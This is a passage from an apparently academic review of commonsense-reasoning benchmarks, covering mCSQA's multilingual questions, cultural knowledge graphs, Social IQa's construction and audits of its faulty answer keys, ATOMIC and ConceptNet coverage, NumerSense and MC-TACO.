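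| Russian | 680,205 | 3,901 (all available) | 8,277 |
| Portuguese | 473,709 | 6,000 | 15,823 |
| Japanese | 363,663 | 6,000 | 14,618 |
| Dutch | 267,641 | 6,000 | 15,267 |
| Chinese | 242,746 | 6,000 | 15,195 |

The number of terms ConceptNet has in a language is a poor guide to how much commonsense knowledge it holds in that language. ConceptNet has twelve times as many French terms as Chinese terms, but its French data yielded fewer than 6,000 question sets. Its Spanish data, with about 783,000 terms, yielded so few question sets that Sakai and colleagues left Spanish out of mCSQA.

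French and Spanish lack the right kind of triple, although mCSQA attributes the problem to sparse data. Most of the entries in both languages are probably dictionary data from Wiktionary. Speer and colleagues note that rarer words tend to have only general links such as Synonym and RelatedTo, which are useless for these tests. Dictionary data can make a language look far better covered than it is. Latin has 1.3 million terms, more than German. Northern Sami, which has a few tens of thousands of speakers, has slightly more terms than Arabic.

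ConceptNet covers Japanese better because people contributed facts and associations directly, some through nadya.jp, a word game that the ConceptNet paper *An open, multilingual knowledge graph* lists as a source. Kurihara and colleagues found about ten times as many question sets in Japanese as Sakai and colleagues did in French, though the two groups used somewhat different filters.

Many other languages have too few triples of any kind. ConceptNet had 21,163 terms in Hindi, 12,648 in Swahili, 9,907 in Bengali and 2,672 in Yoruba, and some terms in the smaller languages connect to the rest of the graph only through translations into a larger language. A program could follow these translations to borrow triples from English, but the questions would then reflect English speakers' common sense, which mCSQA was meant to avoid.

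Even in the languages that reached 6,000 question sets, some of the material is about words. The 22 permitted relations include Antonym, DerivedFrom and EtymologicallyDerivedFrom. The last two may explain why the options for a Dutch question about what gambling is include *kansspel* (game of chance), *gelijkspel* (draw) and *steekspel* (joust), all formed from *spel* (game). In a Russian question about the sound a contented cat makes, all five options are forms of words for purring. The correct answer is the only noun, so a Russian speaker could pick it on grammar alone.

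### Scores and transfer between languages

The scores below are from the mCSQA test set. The prompt for GPT-3.5 included no worked examples, and the prompt for GPT-4 included three. XLM-R, an older and smaller multilingual model, was trained on mCSQA questions in the language being tested. The human score is again based on the majority answer to each of 100 questions.

| Language | Share of Easy questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | XLM-R | People |
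|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.6% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 77.5% | 93% |
| Japanese | 76.5% | 76.7% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 95% |
| Chinese | 64.0% | 63.6% | 66.9% | 74.1% | 87% |
| German | 81.9% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 75.4% | 96% |
| Portuguese | 78.0% | 77.7% | 78.8% | 76.4% | 93% |
| Dutch | 82.2% | 81.5% | 81.6% | 74.7% | 97% |
| French | 78.2% | 77.1% | 77.4% | 62.3% | 92% |
| Russian | 53.8% | 53.0% | 48.9% | 49.5% | 94% |

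GPT-3.5's scores mostly reflect the filtering. The Easy questions are those it had already answered correctly, so in every language its score is within two points of the percentage of questions that are Easy. Its low score in Russian could mean that it knew less in Russian, that it wrote worse Russian questions, or that the Russian checkers were more lenient. The scores don't show which explanation is right. GPT-4's results follow nearly the same pattern, and both models are now several generations old.

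Sakai and colleagues conclude that writing a question and answering it are different abilities, since GPT-3.5 failed many of its own questions. Some of those failures were probably due to errors in the answer key. People also did worse on the Hard questions than on the Easy ones, and Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that some Hard questions may still be flawed.

mCSQA has training questions in every language, so researchers can use it to measure how well training in one language transfers to another. Sakai and colleagues trained XLM-R on one language at a time and tested it on all eight. Accuracy on Easy questions was usually less than 10% lower than that of a model trained in the test language, but on Hard questions it was more than 20% lower. They take this as a sign that the Hard questions need language-specific knowledge. That is plausible for some of them, but the Hard questions also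 include disputed answer keys and fine distinctions between similar words, and training in another language would help little with either.

In a further experiment, XLM-R was trained on seven languages and tested on the eighth. It scored higher than a model trained only on the test language in English (80.0% to 77.5%), German, Dutch, French and Russian, but lower in Japanese, Chinese (71.3% to 74.1%) and Portuguese. It had six to twelve times as many training questions, which must account for some of its success, but much of what a model learns from these questions evidently carries over to other languages. The limits of this transfer were again clearer on Hard questions, where the model trained without German scored 45.9% in German, compared with 49.1% for the one trained only on German.

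### Collecting what differs between cultures

A language is only a rough stand-in for a culture. Sakai and colleagues point out that people speak English in the United States, Britain, India and Australia, which differ in climate, food and customs. ConceptNet's language codes are broader still. All Arabic dialects share one code, and Indonesian and Malay shared another until version 5.8. A triple also doesn't record where or for whom it is true.

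Several collections record cultural facts explicitly. Tuan-Phong Nguyen and colleagues built CANDLE (2023) with a program that extracted general claims about countries, religions and occupations from a large set of web pages. The program sorted the claims by subject, such as food, clothing or rituals, and grouped those with the same meaning. The same research group built MANGO (2024) by prompting GPT-3.5 for cultural facts, sometimes starting from a culture and sometimes from a concept, and merging similar answers. MANGO contains 167,000 statements on 11,000 cultures, an average of about 15 per culture. CultureAtlas draws on Wikipedia, and CultureBank draws on TikTok and Reddit. All of these sources probably favour customs that outsiders find striking over ones that locals find too ordinary to mention.

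Tonga and colleagues object that such collections store isolated facts, while many customs are sequences, such as the steps from a proposal to a wedding in Indonesia. They used GPT-4o to build a five-country graph meant to record these sequences. The model first wrote triples on 65 subtopics for each country. In three further rounds, it filled in the steps between an action and what followed, then continued the chain. Without duplicates, the graph had 37,363 triples in English and 16,709 in the countries' own languages (for England these are the same). The table shows how the judges from each country rated samples of the graph.

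| Country and language | Triples correct | Triples specific to the country | Chains coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 96.6% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| China, English | 86.9% | 80.8% | 70.2% |
| China, Chinese | 85.2% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| Egypt, English | 89.2% | 56.9% | 96.1% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 82.8% | 13.4% | 89.9% |
| Japan, English | 88.3% | 72.7% | 42.9% |
| Japan, Japanese | 83.4% | 55.9% | 63.9% |
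| Indonesia, English | 81.0% | 40.0% | 72.2% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 70.7% | 42.1% | 73.9% |

The English triples were more often correct for all four countries with two versions, and more often specific to the country for all but Indonesia. Tonga and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4o had less training text in the other languages. The difference in specificity may have another cause, since English text about Egypt often explains the country to foreigners, while Arabic text is more often about ordinary life. England's low specificity figure fits this explanation, because its triples are in its own language.

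The lower-rated triples were at least as useful. When Tonga and colleagues added relevant triples to the prompts of 12 smaller models, Indonesian triples raised the average score on a test of Indonesian customs by 1.0 point and English ones by 0.8. On a similar test for Arab countries, Arabic triples raised the average by 0.4 points and English ones lowered it by 0.7. The differences are small, and some models did worse with the triples than without them.

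### One answer key for all readers

The same judgements give some support to a shared core of common sense. At least 69% of the Arabic triples about Egypt must have been correct but not specifically Egyptian, and at least 56% of the triples about England correct but not specifically English. Sakai and colleagues likewise expect common sense that isn't tied to a particular culture to be much the same in every language, and the transfer between languages fits that view. People in any country could agree that a net is for catching fish. However, Tonga and colleagues asked only Egyptians about Egypt, and a custom that seems universal to two Egyptians may still be unfamiliar in Japan.

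Some questions in mCSQA clearly depend on local knowledge. One asks which kind of German school prepares pupils for the *Abitur*, the school-leaving exam. Most people in Germany know that the answer is *Gymnasium*, but elsewhere this is specialised knowledge. A Japanese question asks for a popular female singer who writes her own songs, and all five options are kinds of seafood. The answer is *ayu*, a river fish and the nickname of the singer Ayumi Hamasaki. Sakai and colleagues admit that this isn't strictly correct but think Japanese speakers would find it satisfactory. They add that *ikura* (salmon roe) would have been a bad distractor because it is the name of a singer popular with younger people. The best answer can therefore depend on a reader's age as well as their country.

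An answer key that is right only in one place causes little trouble when the question names that place. A question like the one about Alex's compliment to Taylor is riskier, because readers everywhere understand it but answer it differently.

Individuals differ as well. Li, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *PCoKG*, criticise ATOMIC for ignoring personality. They had language models play each of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and respond to ATOMIC's events. When asked why PersonX would lock PersonY's keys in PersonY's car, a model answered that it was for fun when playing one type, and to see how quickly PersonY would respond when playing another. This is weak evidence that real people would differ in the same way, because models wrote all the answers and psychologists have criticised the Myers-Briggs types.

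A single answer key is easiest to defend for questions about the uses and parts of common objects, provided people from several countries have checked it. For questions about manners, meals or family life, a test builder could keep only those on which these people agree, or publish a separate key for each country. Separate keys take more work but keep the questions on which people differ.

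## Social IQa: questions about people from ATOMIC

Social IQa draws on ATOMIC and asks why people did something, how they feel about it and what they will do next, whereas the tests described so far draw on ConceptNet and mostly ask about things. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *SOCIAL IQA* how they made its 37,588 questions, each with a short scene and three possible answers. Several of these researchers had also worked on ATOMIC.

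### From an event to a question

The paper's example starts with the ATOMIC event *PersonX spills ___ all over the floor*.

1. A crowdworker adds a name and fills the gap: "Alex spilled food all over the floor."
2. A program adds a question from a template. There is a template for each of ATOMIC's nine relations, and the one for xWant gives "What will Alex want to do next?"
3. A crowdworker makes the scene more specific ("and it made a huge mess"), edits the question if necessary, and writes two right answers and two wrong ones.
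4. Crowdworkers read the same scene with a different question and write two right answers to that. These become wrong answers to the original question.
5. A program picks one right answer at random, along with the wrong answers that follow least from it.

In the finished question, the answer key is *mop up* and the distractors are *taste the food* and *run around in the mess*.

ATOMIC contributes less to Social IQa than ConceptNet does to CommonsenseQA. It supplies the event and the kind of question, but crowdworkers write all the answers, so a false or odd tail in ATOMIC can't directly become the answer marked correct.

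The nine relations produce six types of question, because a question about feelings, for example, can be about PersonX or somebody else.

| Type | Relations | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next actions | xWant, oWant | What will Kai want to do next? | 29% |
| Feelings | xReact, oReact | How would Robin feel afterwards? | 21% |
| Descriptions | xAttr | How would you describe Alex? | 15% |
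| Motives | xIntent | Why did Sydney do this? | 12% |
| Needs and effects | xNeed, xEffect, oEffect | What does Remy need to do before this? | 23% |

Three crowdworkers answered each question, and five more answered those in the validation and test sets. Sap and colleagues took the majority's choice as the correct answer and discarded questions without a majority. This check was stricter than CommonsenseQA's. New crowdworkers then answered a sample of 900 questions from each of those two sets and scored 87% on the validation questions and 84% on the test questions.

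### Question-switching

People who have to invent wrong answers tend to negate the right one or write something unpleasant or absurd. A model can learn to spot these patterns without understanding the scene. One Social IQa question is about what will happen to Tracy, who has just given birth. One of the three options is *throw her baby at the wall*, which in practice leaves only two to choose from.

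The fourth step above, which Sap and colleagues call question-switching, avoids this by using answers that someone gave as correct for a different question about the same event. For the spilled food, the other question was "What did Alex need to do before this?", and the answers were *have slippery hands* and *get ready to eat*. Both suit the scene, but they describe what came before the spill. To reject them, a model has to track the order of events as well as the topic.

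Sap and colleagues compared the tone of the answers using a dictionary that rates words for qualities such as pleasantness and dominance. On both qualities, the switched answers differed from the right ones by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, much less than the handwritten wrong answers did.

Grammar can still reveal a switched answer. In one example, Kai gives Will's computer back after using it to order something from Amazon. The question is what Kai will want to do next, and one option is *wanted to save money on shipping*. Somebody presumably wrote this option to explain why Kai had done it, and even a reader who hasn't seen the scene can tell that it doesn't fit the question.

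A switched answer can also happen to be right. For example, Alex might well want to get ready to eat once the floor is clean. The method depends on ATOMIC's relations being clearly distinct, but the things people want, feel and do after an event often overlap, as with Taylor's response to the compliment.

### What BERT could do with only the answers

Sap and colleagues trained BERT-large on the 33,410 training questions and then tested how much it relied on the scene and the question.

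| What BERT-large was given | Accuracy on validation questions |
|---|---|
| Scene, question and answers | 66.0% |
| Question and answers | 52.7% |
| Scene and answers | 52.1% |
| Answers only | 45.5% |
| (Guessing) | 33.3% |

Given only the answers, BERT-large scored 12 points better than guessing, more than a third of its full advantage of 33 points. Some clues therefore remained in the answers, even though Sap and colleagues had used question-switching and a program that removed validation and test questions that were easy to answer from style.

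The Social IQa paper presents the table as confirmation that the test requires both the scene and the question. The table does show that BERT-large used both, but it also means that a good deal of a 66% score has nothing to do with social understanding. The clues, like the writers' habits in CommonsenseQA, should help a model less if it answers without training on such questions.

BERT-large's mistakes often involved the order of events or which person was which. When Remy gave the concierge her details to check into a hotel, the model predicted that Remy would next want to *arrive at a hotel*. When Alex beat the older and stronger Aubrey at arm wrestling, it predicted that Alex would feel *ashamed*. The second prediction is clearly wrong, but the answer key says *boastful*, and plenty of people win without boasting. *Boastful* is the best of the three options only because the third is *they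 need to practice more*.

### Social knowledge outside the design

Social IQa covers the motives, needs, reactions and next actions that ATOMIC's relations record. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compare it with dozens of other tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. They list seven kinds of mental state and say that Social IQa tests two of them, intentions and emotions. They leave out desires, even though the largest group of questions is about what somebody will want. This is reasonable, because those questions are mostly about what a person will do next, whereas the review's category of desires includes wanting two incompatible things or acting against a stated desire.

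Social IQa also has no template for questions about beliefs, because none of ATOMIC's nine relations records what a person knows or believes. In the classic test of false belief, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Ann moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look for the ball requires distinguishing what she believes from what is true. A crowdworker could write a similar scene, in which Alex's flatmate goes out just before the food is spilled, but the templates would only produce questions such as how the flatmate feels or what the flatmate wants to do, not what the flatmate expects to find on the floor.

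The scenes are also too short to give much history. They average 14 words in the training set, which is enough to say that two people are friends but not that one has let the other down before. *ZenGen* (2026), which introduces the social reasoning test SoMBench, argues that many existing tests neglect this kind of context. The same act can mean different things depending on the people's history, their relative power and the institution they belong to, and the norms that apply may conflict. If Alex spills the food in a restaurant kitchen on a busy evening, hygiene requires her to mop up, but customers are waiting and her manager may have told her never to leave the stove. Social IQa has no systematic way to produce a question about which of these takes priority.

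### Scores since GPT-3

Early results on Social IQa seemed to show a serious limit of large language models. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) reported that GPT-3 scored at most 55% when given up to 35 worked examples. People scored more than 30 points higher, and a model trained on Social IQa's own questions had already reached 83%. GPT-3 did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the main person in a scene than on questions about others. In one scene, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children. Asked what Tracy will want to do next, GPT-3 chose *save up for a vacation*, which is a better guess about Aubrey.

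Social IQa doesn't test false belief, so the researchers also used ToMi, a set of questions about computer-generated stories in which people move objects between containers. GPT-3 correctly answered at least 90% of the questions about where an object was, but at most 60% of those about where somebody would look for it or thought it was. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers concluded that making models larger was probably not the most effective route to social intelligence.

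Part of the gap on Social IQa came from how researchers scored the models. They calculated the probability of each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing the model the alternatives, whereas the human participants saw all three answers together. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, tested a range of open models both ways. Llama 3 70B scored 51.2% when it saw one answer at a time and 72.9% when it saw all three. The best models came within about 5 points of people.

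Borchmann argues that the earlier gap was therefore not good evidence of a lack of social common sense. This is largely right for the models he tested, but less clear for GPT-3. Showing the options helps a model only if it can compare them, and the older Llama 65B reached only 60.1% even when it saw them all.

Later tests confirm that scores depend heavily on the set-up. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) obtained 56% for GPT-3 on the validation questions, while an earlier study they cite had reported 19% on a sample of 400. Since 19% is well below chance, GPT-3 in that earlier study probably often failed to give an answer in the expected form. Mousavi and colleagues also measured 81% for GPT-4 and 80% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Much more capable models have appeared since, but these scores were already close to the human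 87%.

Researchers still use Social IQa to represent social common sense in wider comparisons. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, ran eight open models on it and on many other tests. Social IQa scores had a slightly negative correlation with scores on a large test of academic knowledge (a rank correlation of −0.21), and also with scores on word games and other dialogue games. With only eight models, none of these correlations can be distinguished from zero. The researchers scored the answers by probability, which may have brought back the problem Borchmann describes, so the result may reflect the scoring more than social common sense.

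Newer tests are harder to compare with human performance. The best of 20 models scored 72.08% on SoMBench, but its makers had used models to filter the questions and kept the difficult ones. *NICE* (2026) compared how people and models ranked responses to social situations, using a ranking by experts as the answer key. The models agreed with the experts somewhat more than ordinary people did, averaging 0.751 to the people's 0.704. People were clearly ahead in only one of eleven areas, communication.

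Testing has also moved from having models choose answers to having them take part in social situations. *LUDIUS* (2026) has models control a simulated robot that lives with people. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall. Some weaker models failed partly because they wrote replies without using the command that makes the robot speak, so the residents got no response. Social IQa's multiple-choice questions can't detect that kind of failure.

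### Faulty questions

Mousavi and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit of Social IQa. Two researchers, supervised by a third, reviewed all 1,954 validation questions and found 576 (29.5%) faulty.

| Kind of fault | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 361 | An action assigned to the wrong person, events in an impossible order, or a scene so vague that several answers fit |
| Pragmatic | 130 | Answers that no sensible person would give, or that misjudge how people normally behave |
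| Structural | 85 | Duplicate questions, repeated options or broken grammar |

The semantic faults are the most damaging, since they can leave a careful reader with no good reason to prefer the key. Some pragmatic faults, such as an absurd distractor, may do little harm, because they make a question easier but the key can still be right.

Mousavi and colleagues then removed the faulty questions and rescored the models on the remaining 1,378. The last column below is calculated from the other two and is accurate to about 3 points, because the published scores are rounded.

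| Model | All questions | Without the faulty ones | Faulty ones only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 80% | 92% | 51% |

Every model gained 7 to 12 points. The gain was largest for o1-preview, which went from just behind GPT-4 to just ahead of it. More than two thirds of o1-preview's errors on the full set were on the faulty questions. At this level of ability, a ranking based on the full set may depend on which model's answers happen to match disputed answer keys.

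The auditors describe o1-preview's 92% as better than human accuracy, but the human figure of 87% comes from a sample that still contained the faulty questions. People would presumably do better without them too. The auditors also treated odd-looking model answers as a sign that a question might be faulty. If the reviewers looked harder at questions that models had got wrong, removing the ones they judged faulty would raise the models' scores even if some of those questions were merely difficult.

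*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* avoids this problem because its plausibility ratings didn't depend on any model's answers. For 28 of the 125 Social IQa questions (22.4%), the top-rated answer was not the key. In one of them, Ash retakes a failed test and succeeds, and the question is how Ash will feel. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated *proud* 4.8, *relieved* 4.2 and *accomplished* 3.6, but *proud* is not the key. The question's only flaw is that all three answers are good.

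When other people saw all the options together, they chose the answer marked correct in 71.2% of these 28 questions and 94.4% of the rest. Nine language models averaged 53.8% on the 28 problematic questions and 84.1% on the rest. The best model, Yi 34B, matched people on the rest but fell 10 points behind them on the problematic questions. The two audits used different methods, but both suggest that between a fifth and a third of the questions are unreliable, and that models from 2023 and 2024 were already about as good as people on the others.

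Raters agreed less about how plausible individual answers were in Social IQa (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement) than in CommonsenseQA (0.64). The raters all lived in the United States, so a more varied group would probably have disagreed more.

Mousavi and colleagues also claim that high scores reflect familiar wording more than reasoning. To test this, they had GPT-4o rephrase each of the 1,378 sound questions in five ways. The models' scores varied noticeably between versions, which suggests some sensitivity to wording. However, people checked only 15% of the rephrasings, and a small change of wording can matter when the options are as close as *proud* and *relieved*, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable responses to a changed question.

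### Which graph suits which test

If a model lacks the knowledge a test requires, a researcher can give it facts from a graph. Bauer and Bansal (2021), in *Identify, Align, and Integrate*, developed a way to tell which graph suits which test. They worked mainly with ATOMIC and ConceptNet and used three tests: Social IQa, Physical IQA (about how to achieve practical goals) and MCScript2.0 (about the usual course of everyday activities).

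They first had a program search each graph for facts that connect a question with one of its answers. They then attached the facts to the answers as extra text, trained BERT on the result and checked whether its accuracy improved. Finally, they looked at the questions on which BERT's answer had changed and checked whether the new answer had the more relevant facts. For 100 question-answer pairs from each test, they also judged themselves whether the facts supplied what a reader would need to get from the question to the answer.

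| Test | Questions with connecting facts: ATOMIC | ConceptNet | Facts that supplied what was needed: ATOMIC | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 77% | 66% | 66% | 18% |
| Physical IQA | 24% | 32% | 16% | 22% |
| MCScript2.0 | 90% | 90% | 31% | 43% |

ATOMIC suits Social IQa better, and ConceptNet suits Physical IQA better. The gap between 66% and 18% probably exaggerates the difference, because the ATOMIC facts came from a search that used both question and answer, while the ConceptNet facts came from one that used only the answer. For a scene about a trip to the dentist and a school pick-up, ATOMIC supplied a chain of facts about making an appointment and driving children home. ConceptNet typically supplied relations between words, such as *keep* being the opposite of *get rid*.

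The effect on accuracy is much less certain. On the 2% of Social IQa questions where the strictest search had found separate facts for all three answers, BERT's score rose from 38.1% to 42.9% with facts from ATOMIC. Both scores are close to guessing because BERT had few such questions to learn from. In the validation set, 2% is about 40 questions, and if the number is exactly 42, which fits the published percentages, the whole gain is two questions. With three less strict searches, ATOMIC's facts lowered the score by either about a point or less than half a point.

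### Circular evaluation

Bauer and Bansal expected ATOMIC to suit Social IQa because Social IQa takes its events and question types from ATOMIC. The same dependence affects any system that uses ATOMIC and is scored on Social IQa, whether the system looks up triples, creates new ones with COMET, or trains on questions generated automatically from the graph.

Suppose a system has to predict what Alex will want to do after spilling the food. If it searches ATOMIC for a similar event, it is certain to find one, because the scene came from ATOMIC. The tails under xWant very likely include something about cleaning, so the system chooses *mop up*. Outside the test, the same search would fail for events that ATOMIC doesn't contain. Social IQa can't reveal these gaps, because its questions all start from events in ATOMIC.

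The system can also gain by learning how ATOMIC categorizes social life. After Bauer and Bansal trained BERT on Social IQa with ATOMIC's facts attached, it became much better at telling feelings from wants, as ATOMIC labels them (77.4%, up from 51.7%), but worse at telling intentions from character traits (64.6%, down from 79.0%). Distinguishing feelings (xReact) from wants (xWant) is useful on a test with switched answers, where the distractor may come from the other category, but it is less obviously useful for understanding people.

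The circularity is only partial. Crowdworkers wrote new answers for Social IQa, so a system can't look them up in ATOMIC. Sap and colleagues also split the scenes into training, validation and test sets the same way as ATOMIC's events. A system that learns only from ATOMIC's training events has therefore not seen the tails for the test events. This precaution fails when a system searches the whole graph, so researchers who report results using ATOMIC should say which part they used.

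A higher score on Social IQa is thus fair evidence that a system can find a relevant triple and use it. To show that ATOMIC helps with social situations in general, researchers need questions from another source. One such source is MCScript2.0, where ATOMIC's facts raised BERT's accuracy from 80.3% to 83.0% on the 88% of questions that had facts for both answers. This gain is smaller than the one on Social IQa but more persuasive, because it covers most of the test. But only one of the four search methods produced it, and the other three lowered the score.

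Similar evidence supports using Social IQa as training material. Sap and colleagues trained BERT-large on it before training and testing the model on COPA, a collection of questions about causes and effects that experts wrote years before ATOMIC existed. The added training raised the average score over several runs from 75.0% to 80.1%, and the best from 80.8% to 83.4%. Practice with multiple-choice questions might explain some of the gain. But the score was only 76.2% when they instead used a similarly large set of questions about other kinds of situations, so the social content seems to have helped as well.

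## NumerSense and MC-TACO: number and time

Neither ConceptNet nor ATOMIC has a relation for how many legs a bird has or how long a shower lasts. Both graphs can store a number or a length of time only as part of a phrase, where a program can't easily use it. Researchers therefore needed other material to test this knowledge. NumerSense tests knowledge of numbers using volunteers' sentences from OMCS, the project from which ConceptNet grew, and MC-TACO tests knowledge of time using ordinary text.

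### NumerSense

*Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced NumerSense, a set of cloze items in which the missing word is a number, as in "A bird usually has ___ legs". The researchers searched OMCS for sentences containing any of 12 number words (*no* and *zero* to *ten*). Many of the sentences were false, misspelled or unrelated to numerical common sense, so the researchers cleaned them up by hand and had graduate students check them in two rounds. They kept only the 1,131 sentences that every checker accepted. That is few for a collection that already had some 400,000 items in 2002, partly because the checking was strict.

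| Subject | Share of items | Example (answer in italics) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 35.2% | A bicycle has *two* tires. |
| Miscellaneous | 17.5% | There are *no* princes in the United States. |
| Biology | 13.5% | Ants have *six* legs. |
| Geometry | 11.7% | A cube has *six* faces. |
| Arithmetic | 7.3% | I will be *ten* next year, as I am nine now. |
| Units | 6.3% | There are *seven* days in a week. |
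| Physics | 5.7% | Water will freeze at *zero* degrees centigrade. |
| Geography | 2.9% | The world contains *seven* continents. |

Geometry, arithmetic, units, physics and geography make up a third of the items. Most people learn these facts at school, so Do and colleagues would probably class many of them as referenced knowledge rather than common sense.

NumerSense's scoring avoids LAMA's main problem because a model ranks only the 12 number words. A reasonable answer such as *strong* can't outrank *two* as the description of a bird's legs. Most questions also have only one correct number.

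ConceptNet has a minor role in the test. Lin and colleagues noticed that BERT's answer changed from the correct *four* to *two* when they put *round* before *wheels*. To test this more widely, they looked up ConceptNet triples such as (wheel, HasProperty, round) and added the adjectives to the sentences. People selected or edited the adjectives to keep the sentences true and natural. The test has 3,145 items, including these altered versions.

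| | Original items | With altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.9% | 24.7% |
| BERT-large | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 45.9% | 35.7% |
| BERT-large, trained on number sentences | 50.0% | 43.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on number sentences | 54.1% | 47.5% |
| People, from memory | 89.7% | 88.3% |
| People, with access to the web | 96.3% | 93.7% |

The training data consisted of 10,492 similar sentences from GenericsKB, a collection of general statements extracted from text. The human scores come from a sample of 300 items, using the majority answer of three people for each item. The models' scores are from 2020 and don't show what current models can do.

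A further experiment suggests why BERT gave birds four legs. Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into the first blank of "a ___ usually has ___ legs" and averaged BERT-large's predictions for the second. *Four* received a probability of 39.3% and *two* 18.3%. BERT-large favored *four* whatever the subject was, just as it favored *pain* in LAMA, so a correct answer about a dog or a table is weak evidence that it had learned anything about dogs or tables.

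#### Size, weight and speed

NumerSense covers exact counts up to ten, so it can include a question about a spider's legs but not a centipede's. Sizes, weights and speeds don't fit the format because they vary. Lin and colleagues give the example of a tiger that weighs around 120 kg. A fair question about a tiger's weight would have to accept a range of answers, and neither ConceptNet nor ATOMIC has ranges that could be used to build an answer key.

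ConceptNet's HasProperty relation can describe an elephant as large and a mouse as small, but such words have no fixed scale, since a small elephant is still much bigger than a large mouse. Direct comparisons would avoid this problem. Ilievski and colleagues count 813,000 of them in WebChild, including that a car is faster than a bike and a lion is larger than a hyena. But they warn that WebChild contains many duplicates and errors, so a test builder would have to check the comparisons first.

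### What the graphs record about time

Both graphs contain much information about the order of events. In ConceptNet, HasPrerequisite links an activity to what it requires, and other relations give its steps. For example, the first step of eating may be cooking and the last may be getting rid of the containers. ATOMIC records what a person needs to do before an event and what happens afterwards. ATOMIC 2020 adds two relations, isBefore and isAfter, that are only about sequence. The table shows what Hwang and colleagues list for the event *X runs out of steam*.

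| Relation | Tail | What it gives | Triples in ATOMIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xNeed | do something tiring | what has to come first | 128,955 |
| xEffect | drinks some water | what follows as a result | 115,124 |
| isAfter | X exercises in the gym | what came earlier | 22,453 |
| isBefore | X hits the showers | what comes later | 23,208 |
| HasSubEvent | become tired | a step within the event | 12,845 |

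The isBefore and isAfter relations together have 45,661 triples, or 3.4% of the graph. To collect them, Hwang and colleagues showed crowdworkers an event and asked for one event before it and one after it, which made a three-sentence story. In one story, X wakes up 15 minutes late, is in a hurry to get to work, and then drives too fast. The later event doesn't have to depend on the earlier one or be something X wants. For instance, in one triple X pushes their luck before getting a broken nose. The triples therefore show an order that made sense in a crowdworker's story, which may not be the usual one.

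Combining the graphs lost some information about order. ConceptNet has separate relations for the first and last steps of an activity, but Hwang and colleagues merged both into HasSubEvent, so ATOMIC 2020 lists the steps without showing which comes first. A researcher could look up the missing order in ConceptNet, but Sap and colleagues found only 25% of ATOMIC's events there.

Order is also all that these relations give. From the triples about running out of steam, a program can work out that X exercised, got tired and took a shower. It can't answer any of these questions:

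- How long was X in the gym? (An hour is likely, and ten hours is not.)
- How often does X go?
- At what time of day do people usually exercise?
- Will X still be tired next week?

A phrase occasionally contains such a detail, like the 15 minutes in the story about being late for work. But no relation marks it as a length of time, and it describes one imagined morning rather than how late people usually wake up.

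#### Testing order with the graphs

Social IQa partly tests the order of events, through questions based on xNeed and xWant. Hwang and colleagues' evaluation of COMET uses isBefore and isAfter directly. For example, given *X runs out of steam* and isBefore, the model must write a later event. Crowdworkers then judge the result with the relation worded as "happens before". BART's 84.5% covers all 23 relations, so it is not a score for order alone.

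This method is also better at detecting nonsense than at detecting a wrong order. People drink water both before and after they run out of steam, so *X drinks some water* would be a correct answer under either relation. Multiple-choice questions built from the triples would have the same weakness, because a distractor taken from the earlier events could often come later too. A good question about order needs events that can happen in only one sequence, such as buying a ticket and boarding the train, and the graph doesn't mark which events those are.

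### MC-TACO

Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*, built MC-TACO to test five kinds of knowledge about time. ConceptNet and ATOMIC lack four of these kinds, which account for four fifths of the 1,893 questions.

| Category | What the questions are about | Questions | Relation in the graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | how long an event takes | 440 | none |
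| Frequency | how often it happens | 433 | none |
| Typical time | when it usually happens | 371 | none |
| Order | what comes before or after it | 370 | several |
| Stationarity | whether a state lasts for a very long time or indefinitely | 279 | none |

Each question is about a sentence taken at random from MultiRC, a reading test with passages from nine kinds of text. Zhou and colleagues built the questions in four steps:

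1. A crowdworker reads the sentence and writes a question about one of the five categories, with a correct answer. No word or phrase in the sentence may give the answer away.
2. Two other crowdworkers check the question. If both approve, each adds one correct and one incorrect answer, for a total of five.
3. A program expands these to as many as 20. It changes times and quantities by rule (*1 day* to *10 days*, *once a week* to *twice a month*), has BERT replace single words, and finds similar events in a list of 60,000 phrases.
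4. Four crowdworkers label every answer as likely, unlikely or invalid. An answer stays only if all four call it likely or all four call it unlikely.

The last step removes the guesswork that makes distractors from ConceptNet unreliable. An answer is never marked wrong just because a graph lacks it or because the program changed it. For a question about how long a company chairman spoke, *30 minutes* and *1 hour* are both correct, while *9 hours* and *twenty seconds* are wrong. But the test leaves out the cases in between. Four people might well disagree about a speech of three hours, for example, and that answer would then be excluded.

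Under the strict rule, a system that rejected every answer would get 17.4% of the test questions completely right, so about one question in six has no correct answer left. People had proposed three correct answers to each of those questions, but the four labellers can't have agreed on any of them. It is therefore hard to get several people to agree on a fact about time, even when two checkers have approved the question.

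#### Scoring

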